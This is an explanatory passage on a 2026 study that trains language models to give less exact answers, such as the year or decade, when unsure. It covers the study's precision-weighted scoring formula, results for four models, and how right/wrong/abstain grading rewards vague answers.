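All these experiments allow only a full answer or none, but someone who isn't sure of a date often knows the year or the decade. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give these less exact answers. They asked each model the same question 20 times and looked for the most exact value that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies disagreed about the day and month of Einstein's birth but agreed on 1879, the training target was "1879". If the replies shared nothing, the target was "I don't know".

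Their score gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and up to 1 for a right one, depending on how far it narrows a span of 1,000 years. For an answer that leaves w years open, the score is

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365).

A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, about 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure of the day and 90 per cent sure of the year. Giving the day scores −0.40 on average (0.3 − 0.7), abstaining scores 0, and giving the year scores about 0.39 (0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1). If only the exact day scored points, the model should abstain, and the user would not get the year, which was probably right.

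The next table gives average scores on dates of birth and death. The last column shows what the untrained model would have scored if its answers were all cut to the same level of detail, such as the year, using the level that scored best on the test.

| Model | Before training | After training | Best single level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
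| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Ministral and Qwen beat the best single level of precision, so they had learned to be exact on some questions and vague on others. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better if every date it gave had been cut to the year. On other kinds of question, training raised Gemma's accuracy from 25 to 36 per cent but often replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh prefer an abstention to an error, and by that standard training made Gemma's replies worse more often than it made them better.

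A scheme with only three outcomes handles partial answers badly, such as "1879" when the target is 14 March 1879. Marking the answer wrong gives it the same score as a false date, while marking it right lets a model raise its score by being vague. Cutting LFM's answers down to the century raised its accuracy on dates from 14 to 87 per cent, although those answers earned only 0.03 points on average.

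Evaluators can avoid this by giving more credit to right answers that are more exact. Abstention then ranks lowest in information, level with an answer so vague that it rules nothing out. Yes/no questions have no partial answers, so three outcomes are enough for them.
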